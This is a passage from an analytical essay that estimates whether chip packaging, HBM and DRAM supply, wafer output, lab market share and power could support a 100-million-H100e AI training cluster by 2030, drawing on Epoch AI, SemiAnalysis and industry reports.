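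Packaging is also cheap compared with the rest of the chip. TSMC puts only 10–20% of its capital spending, or $6–13 billion in 2026, into packaging, testing and masks combined, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* relays a report, unconfirmed by TSMC, of a coming price rise. Epoch AI prices the type of CoWoS that Blackwell uses at about $17,000 a wafer. With ten packages per wafer, a 20% increase would add about $340 to each package, too little to make the buyer of a trillion-dollar cluster cancel an order.

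Buyers also have alternatives. Intel's EMIB connects dies through small silicon bridges in the base of the package instead of a full-size silicon interposer. TrendForce reports that the EMIB-T version already supports packages of more than six reticles, and that Intel plans more than twelve by 2028. AsiaAI.FYI describes EMIB as an option for Google's and Amazon's custom chips, and says that the packaging firm Amkor and the chipmaker UMC are receiving orders that TSMC cannot fill. Contract packagers such as Amkor and ASE add capacity that is not included in the table above.

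TSMC has little reason to resist these rivals while its own packaging lines are full. According to StatementDog's summary of the July earnings call, TSMC answered a question about EMIB-T by saying that more packaging from competitors helps it sell wafers.

### Why HBM uses so many wafers

To make HBM, a manufacturer thins DRAM dies, stacks eight or twelve of them on a base die and connects the layers with vertical wires through the silicon. A wafer of HBM holds only a quarter to a third as many bits as a wafer of ordinary DRAM, a ratio Dwarkesh Patel gave in his interview with Dylan Patel. The vertical wires and the circuits for a very wide connection take up space that could otherwise store data. Bonding failures also compound as layers are added. If each of twelve layers had a 99% chance of bonding correctly, only 89% of the stacks would work.

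HBM production has nevertheless grown very fast. Epoch AI estimates that the total memory bandwidth of AI chips shipped, meaning how much data their HBM can deliver per second, has grown by a factor of 4.0–4.5 a year. Micron put the HBM market at $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. On that record, Aschenbrenner was right for about the first year. But makers achieved this growth partly by moving existing DRAM wafers to HBM, which by 2026 had caused a shortage of DRAM for other uses.

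Patel said that ordinary DRAM had gone from $3–4 a gigabyte to about $12, which adds roughly $100 to the cost of an iPhone with 12 GB. In March he expected smartphone sales to fall from 1.1 billion a year to about 800 million in 2026 and 500–600 million in 2027. Most of the lost sales would be cheap phones, which contain less memory, so the drop would free less memory than if it were spread evenly across all phones. Consumer devices still accounted for more than half of memory demand, so AI companies can buy a larger share of the supply, but at a rising cost to everyone else.

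The underlying problem is a lack of fab buildings. Memory makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building new ones. They started again only after prices had risen, so Patel expects no major new fab space before late 2027 or 2028. In the meantime, SK Hynix and Samsung are getting more output from their existing plants.

### What the three makers have sold and plan to build

SK Hynix, the world's second-largest memory maker, is a main supplier of HBM to Nvidia. Long-term agreements cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, according to Ganglani (2026), in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*. The company said its DRAM and HBM were effectively sold out through 2029, counting orders still under negotiation, according to 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*. Customers were asking for more than twice the HBM it could supply.

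As a seller, SK Hynix benefits from such statements, but its accounts support them. Its operating margin reached 80% in the third quarter of 2026, which would be hard to sustain if buyers could buy elsewhere.

SK Hynix's M15X fab in Cheongju should reach full capacity at the end of 2026, and the first fab of its Yongin complex is due to start up in 2027. Wang (2026), in *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years*, reports that even this faster schedule will not meet the demand the company projects. The company's Indiana plant will begin volume production of HBM in the third quarter of 2029, according to The Korea Times' *SK Hynix to start US AI chip output in 2029* (2026), but its production line will stack and package memory without adding DRAM wafers.

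SK Hynix expects the shortage to last through 2030. It warned on its October call that more fabs do not automatically mean more supply, because newer processes need more equipment and each shrink adds fewer bits (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*). It is building the shells of its new fabs sooner than planned, but will open the cleanrooms in stages and install machines only as demand appears. By late October, its shares had fallen by just over half from their mid-year peak, partly because investors feared AI spending would slow. If those fears grow, SK Hynix could leave finished buildings partly empty, which would leave less memory for a 2030 cluster.

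Samsung may now be a larger HBM supplier than SK Hynix. The research firm Bernstein estimated that Samsung's HBM revenue passed SK Hynix's in the third quarter of 2026, according to 권 and 박. it-daily's *DRAM Shortage Looms as Major Memory Makers Reportedly Sell Out 2027 Capacity* relays a trade report, based on unnamed sources, that Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron have all committed their entire DRAM and HBM output for 2027. According to a headline on AsiaAI.FYI, 70% of Samsung's memory capacity is under contract until 2031.

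Micron is the smallest of the three in HBM. Its HBM revenue was nearly $2 billion in the summer quarter of 2025, about a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate of the world total. According to Patel, Micron bought a fab from a Taiwanese maker of older chips to get space sooner.

AI companies may still get memory that is "sold out", because SK Hynix's 14 contract customers include the largest cloud companies, which are also the most likely to build a giant cluster. The contracts mainly hurt newcomers, who could find little to buy before 2030. The contracts do not show whether total output will be large enough.

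### How much of the world's DRAM the cluster would take

Patel's figures imply that the 8-bit cluster would need 6.1 million DRAM wafers. World output is uncertain, but 2 million wafers a month, or 24 million a year, is a reasonable round assumption. The cluster would then take about a quarter of a year's output. A cluster of 100 million H100e at 16 bits would take 54%, and a 100 GW site would take 58%. If the industry made 50% more wafers by 2030, these shares would fall to 17%, 36% and 39%.

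A GPU with 288 GB of HBM uses as much wafer area as roughly 860–1,150 GB of ordinary DRAM, enough for 72 to 96 iPhones. The 8-bit cluster has 11.4 million such GPUs, so its HBM alone would displace the memory of 0.8 to 1.1 billion iPhones. That is close to the total number of smartphones sold worldwide each year when Patel spoke.

One cluster at 8 bits is therefore possible, but it would be harder than Aschenbrenner's word "easy" suggests. The industry would have to build DRAM fabs on a large scale by about 2028, and the cluster would compete for memory with inference, rival labs and a consumer market that has already given up much of its supply. At 16 bits, or at 100 GW, the cluster would need a share of world memory that no single buyer is likely to get.

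### Could accelerators use ordinary DRAM?

Dwarkesh Patel asked whether AI companies could do without HBM, since ordinary DRAM stores three to four times as much per wafer. Slower memory might be acceptable for AI agents that work for hours in the background, because they do not need to answer instantly.

The difficulty is getting data into the chip. All of an accelerator's connections leave through its edges, and a die of 26 × 33 mm has little edge to spare. An HBM4 stack takes up 11–13 mm of it. Over that width, Patel compared:

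- HBM4: 2,048 connections × 10 billion transfers a second ÷ 8 bits per byte ≈ 2.5 TB per second.
- DDR5, the ordinary DRAM of PCs and servers: 64–128 connections × 8 billion transfers ÷ 8 ≈ 0.06–0.13 TB per second.

HBM4 delivers about 200 GB a second per millimetre of die edge, compared with about 5–10 for DDR5. Switching from HBM4 to DDR5 would quadruple the bits from each wafer but cut bandwidth by a factor of 20 to 40. The logic die would then sit idle much of the time, so the switch would save DRAM but waste 3 nm wafers.

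Patel also argued that customers do not want slow models. He thought Anthropic could run its Opus 4.6 model at half speed and charge a quarter or a fifth as much, but it did not offer this. That objection matters less for a training cluster, which has no customers waiting. Ordinary pre-training also reuses each piece of data for many calculations, so it can work with somewhat slower memory. But a 20-fold loss is probably too much even for pre-training, and reinforcement learning depends heavily on bandwidth.

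Shorter HBM stacks are a more practical way to save wafers. Some of SK Hynix's customers are considering a move from twelve layers to eight. The same number of DRAM dies would then make 50% more stacks, each with its full set of connections. SK Hynix expects larger-capacity dies in the next generation, HBM4E, to make up much of the lost storage. If those dies take no more wafer area, shorter stacks could cut the number of HBM wafers the cluster needs by up to a third. The cluster's size in H100e would stay the same, but each accelerator would probably hold less of a model and its working data.

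## How much AI computing power could be made by 2030, and how much one cluster could get

In August 2024, two months after Aschenbrenner's essay, Epoch AI studied whether training runs could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. As part of that study, it estimated the world's total output of accelerators and one lab's share of it. Its median estimate for one lab's training was 100 million H100e, the same number as in Aschenbrenner's forecast.

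### Epoch AI's 2024 model

The model has four main inputs:

1. **Growth in production.** Epoch AI cut TSMC's forecast of 50% a year to 35% in chip volume, because prices were rising too. AMD's forecast implied about 60%, and CoWoS capacity had been growing 30–100% a year. The model lets the output of GPU dies grow by 30–100% a year.
2. **Wafers.** TSMC makes 100,000–330,000 leading-edge wafers a month, and this grows by 5–20% a year. The total by 2030 is 10–37 million wafers, of which data-centre GPUs get about 20%.
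3. **One lab's share.** A single lab holds 10–40% of the world's AI chips. Meta reportedly bought a quarter of the H100s that went to major companies in 2023.
4. **Training.** The lab uses about 80% of its chips for training. The reasoning is that serving a model takes about as much computing as training it did, while training the next one takes four times as much.

The result ranges from 20 million to 400 million H100e, mostly because Epoch AI was unsure how fast packaging and HBM would grow. If a lab holds 25% of the world's chips and trains on 80% of them, the median implies a world stock of about 500 million H100e.

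The study contains another figure of 100 million, which is easy to confuse with the median. A training run that kept to the fourfold trend would need almost 20 million H100e in 2030. If one lab could get at most 20% of production, the world would have to make about 100 million H100e to supply that run. Epoch AI expected electricity to run short before chips, so the run it judged likely to be feasible was the smaller one, of almost 20 million H100e.

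Some of the inputs are now out of date. SemiAnalysis estimates that AI takes just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026. Epoch AI had noted that Nvidia might outbid Apple for wafers, but left this out of its main calculation. It also calculated an upper bound by giving AI all of TSMC's capacity at 5 nm and below, which produced about ten times the main result.

The estimate that wafer capacity will grow 5–20% a year also looks cautious, since TSMC is raising its capital spending by about 50% in 2026. Epoch AI calculated that if spending kept growing at that pace, capacity would grow 27% a year.

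The 80% share for training is probably too high, because serving models has become a much bigger business. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A lab with that much demand has good reason to use more of its chips to serve customers.

### Sales so far

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, from January 2026, estimated that chip designers had sold more than 15 million H100e in total. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the total at about 16 million at the end of September 2025 and 20 million at the end of that year. The 90% intervals for most of its estimates span a factor of about two. Epoch AI counts chips when they are delivered, which can be months before they run in a data centre.

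Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further since, but the apparent slowdown is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had not yet recorded any Rubin sales in its quarter ending in July 2026.

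This growth rate gives a rough figure for the third quarter of 2026:

- Sales in the fourth quarter of 2025 were about 4.5 million H100e.
- Three quarters of growth at 2.5 times a year: 4.5 × 2.5^0.75 ≈ 9 million.
- Total sold by the end of September 2026: 20 + 5.7 + 7.1 + 9 ≈ 42 million.

According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. Multiplying the September 2025 figure of 16 million by 2.6 also gives 42 million. Both calculations use the same sales data, so errors in that data could affect both. Google's TPUs probably make up about 2 million of the 9 million, after doubling in one quarter.

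Aschenbrenner's shipment figures agree well with these numbers. He gave 5–10 million H100e for 2024. The entries in Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* add up to 3.4 million for the first three quarters of that year and a little over 5 million for all four. Sales in 2025 were about 13 million, and new capacity that year was 2.7 times that of 2024, which implies about 4.8 million for 2024. For 2026 he expected "tens of millions". If sales grow 2.5-fold from 2025, they will reach about 33 million.

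### Projecting output to 2030

The table extends sales to 2030 at five growth rates. At 2x a year, for example, sales reach 9 × 2^4.25 ≈ 171 million H100e in the last quarter of 2030 and total about 540 million for the year.

| Yearly growth | Made in 2030, starting from Q4 2025 | Made in 2030, starting from Q3 2026 | Total sold by end of 2030 | AI capital spending in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
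| 1.3x | 60 million | 100 million | 330 million | $1 trillion |
| 1.5x | 120 million | 170 million | 470 million | $1.8 trillion |
| 1.75x | 240 million | 320 million | 720 million | $3.3 trillion |
| 2x | 450 million | 540 million | 1.1 billion | $5.6 trillion |
| 2.5x | 1.3 billion | 1.3 billion | 2.2 billion | $14 trillion |

The spending column starts from $1 trillion in 2026, a level that Epoch AI expects the industry to approach, and assumes that computing per dollar keeps improving by 30% a year. At that rate, the industry could make 100 million H100e in 2030 without spending more than it does now. If computing production grew 2.5x a year, spending would exceed a tenth of today's world economic output. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI began to speed up the economy dramatically.

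Part of the growth comes from better chips. Performance per chip has grown about 1.6x a year since 2015, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. At that pace, growth of 2.5x a year needs only about 55% more chips each year, which is within the range Epoch AI chose in 2024. But, as with the B100, counting chips understates the demand for wafers.

The higher growth rates soon run into the limits on wafers and memory. If 2030's chips used as many wafers per H100e as Rubin, and DRAM output grew by half, the needs would be:

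| Yearly growth | 3 nm wafers in 2030 | DRAM wafers in 2030 | Share of world DRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 3.4 million | 10 million | 29% |
| 1.75x | 6.3 million | 20 million | 54% |
| 2x | 11 million | 33 million | 91% |
| 2.5x | 25 million | 79 million | 220% |

TSMC's 3 nm lines would make 3.1–5.1 million wafers in 2030 if their output grew 30% a year, and 2 nm lines might add about as many. That would be enough for growth of 1.5x and probably 1.75x. Growth of 2x would need nearly all the world's DRAM and almost reach Patel's EUV limit of about 560 million H100e.

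Doubling AI computing production every year would still take about 7 million logic wafers, even if computing power per wafer improved as much again as it did from the H100 to Rubin. Annual growth of 1.5–1.75x is therefore the most plausible range, which would mean 170–320 million H100 equivalents made in 2030. The upper end already assumes that AI takes more than half of all DRAM.

A cluster running by early 2030 would mostly use chips made in 2029 or earlier. At these growth rates, the industry would make about 115–180 million H100e in 2029.

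### How other forecasts compare

Published forecasts for 2030 use gigawatts, dollars and numbers of chips. The table below converts gigawatts to H100e using Rubin's 2.8 million H100e per gigawatt of server power. FLOP, or floating-point operations, are the individual calculations a chip performs.

| Forecast | Published figure | In H100e | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enverus | 18–35 GW | 50–98 million | AI chips in 2030 |
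| Patel | 200 GW | 560 million | Most that EUV tools allow in a year |
| *AI in 2030* | ~$100 billion | ~10 million | Largest training runs |
| Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt | 10³⁶ FLOP | 16 trillion for a year | Limit from skilled labour |

The estimate from Enverus, an energy research firm, looks low partly because the conversion from gigawatts to H100e uses Rubin's efficiency. According to Epoch AI, leading chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year. If that continues, a chip released in 2029 would do 2.7 times as much computation per watt as Rubin, and 18–35 GW would power about 140–270 million H100e. That is close to the range for 1.5–1.75x growth. Better energy efficiency would not raise Patel's limit in the same way, because that limit is based on a count of wafers and tools.

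Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that if current trends in AI training continue, training runs will cost on the order of $100 billion by 2030. Aschenbrenner's trillion-dollar cluster implies a price of $10,000 per H100-equivalent (H100e), so $100 billion would buy about 10 million H100e. This figure is based on how fast labs have been scaling up, so it can be far below what the chip industry could supply.

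The 2025 study by Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt puts the limit from skilled labour far out of reach. At full speed, 100 million H100e perform about 6 × 10³⁰ operations in a year:

- 100 million × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 31.6 million seconds ≈ 6.2 × 10³⁰.
- 10³⁶ ÷ 6.2 × 10³⁰ ≈ 160,000.

It would take 160,000 such clusters running for a year to reach the ceiling. A shortage of construction workers or chip engineers could still delay particular fabs and data centres, but this ceiling does not show whether the cluster can be built by 2030.

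### How much one lab could get

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, or 10–15% of the world's working AI chips. It based this on the 1.9 GW of data-centre capacity that OpenAI had disclosed and the mix of chips that Nvidia was selling. Anthropic probably had a little over 1 million H100e and xAI 600,000–700,000. These three companies and the AI labs at Google and Meta together probably had less than half of the world's supply.

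The computing power a company owns can be a misleading measure of how much its AI lab has available. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, but its lab, Google DeepMind, probably used a little less than half of that. Google rents out much of the rest or uses it for other products. OpenAI and Anthropic own few chips and rent most of the computing power they use.

A lab that used 80% of its chips for training would need 125 million H100e to train on 100 million. That would be 26% of all the chips sold by the end of 2030 at 1.5x growth, or 17% at 1.75x. If the lab could use only half of its chips for training, it would need 42% or 28%, respectively. The leading lab would therefore need a larger share than OpenAI had in 2025, probably about twice as large.

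The leading labs are gaining a larger share of the world's AI computing power. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in each of 2024 and 2025, while the world total tripled in 2025. In an illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world total, and their share grows by a third each year. They would reach 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five. If they split the 80% evenly, each would have enough for the cluster.

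But the illustration assumes that the world total keeps tripling, and the supply of wafers and memory is unlikely to grow fast enough for that. Once the two labs hold most of the supply, they can grow only about as fast as the industry. Rivals also have money and long-term contracts. A share of 20–30% for one lab is plausible by 2030, though it would take more consolidation than the industry has seen so far.

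### One site or several

The largest single site is much smaller than a leading lab's total. In September 2024, xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis reached 100,000 H100e, matching Aschenbrenner's figure for that year. He predicted about 1 million for 2026. In its June 2026 list of large data centres, Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to reach 1.1 million in July. Epoch AI's *AI chips* still described it in November as the world's largest AI data centre. Several companies use Colossus 2, so a single training run may not be able to use all of it.

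The record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is growth of 3.3x a year. Aschenbrenner's tenfold growth every two years is almost the same rate. If the trend continued from Colossus 2, one site would reach 100 million H100e in the spring of 2030.

The plans known in mid-2026 imply slower growth. The largest site on Epoch AI's list for January 2028 is Meta's Hyperion, at 3.7 million H100e. Growing from 1.1 million to 3.7 million in a year and a half is about 2.2x a year. At that rate, the largest site would reach roughly 40 million by the end of 2030. Companies may announce larger sites for 2028, but they would have to do so soon.

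The largest site has also held only 2–3% of all AI computing power sold so far. At 3%, it would have 14–22 million H100e at the end of 2030 if sales grew 1.5–1.75x a year. To reach 100 million, it would need 14–21% of all AI computing power sold by then.

A projection of the leading supercomputer arrives at a similar size. Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, extended past trends to a machine in 2030 with two million chips, a power need of 9 GW and a hardware cost of $200 billion. Two conversions give its size in H100e:

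- By chips: 2 million × 8.8 H100e per Rubin ≈ 18 million.
- By power: 9 GW ÷ 1.25 for cooling and losses × 2.8 million ≈ 20 million.

The machine would have about a fifth of the computing power of Aschenbrenner's cluster, with about a fiftieth as many chips. Each H100e would cost about $10,000–11,000, close to his figure.

Power is the main obstacle to putting 100 million H100e in one place. In its 2024 study, Epoch AI thought a single campus could have 1–5 GW by 2030 but was unlikely to exceed 10 GW. Even at 8 bits, the cluster needs 45 GW. That is nearly the combined projected capacity of 93 large "AI factories", about 50 GW according to Morales (2026), *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*.

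Linking sites makes the cluster much more feasible. Epoch AI estimated that one developer could get 2–45 GW across the United States, with a central estimate of about 8 GW. The top of that range is just enough for the 8-bit cluster. Epoch AI assumed that US power supply would grow no faster than utilities and analysts forecast, but a company willing to pay for new power plants could get more.

Google reportedly trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centres. In such a run, each site processes part of a batch of data, and the sites then exchange the resulting updates to the model. Epoch AI calculated how much distance would slow this down:

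1. A signal takes about 55 milliseconds to go round an 11,000 km fibre loop connecting major US data centres.
2. Each update needs two trips, or 110 milliseconds.
3. A 300-day run therefore has time for about 240 million updates.
4. With 60 million tokens (pieces of text) per update, that allows a run of about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP.

This is far more than the 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP that Epoch AI expected from 100 million H100e. Bandwidth is a tighter limit. Epoch AI expected connections of 4–20 petabits per second by 2030, enough for runs of 3 × 10²⁹ to 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. At the low end, the links would be too slow to make full use of the cluster, but laying more fibre would cost little compared with the chips.
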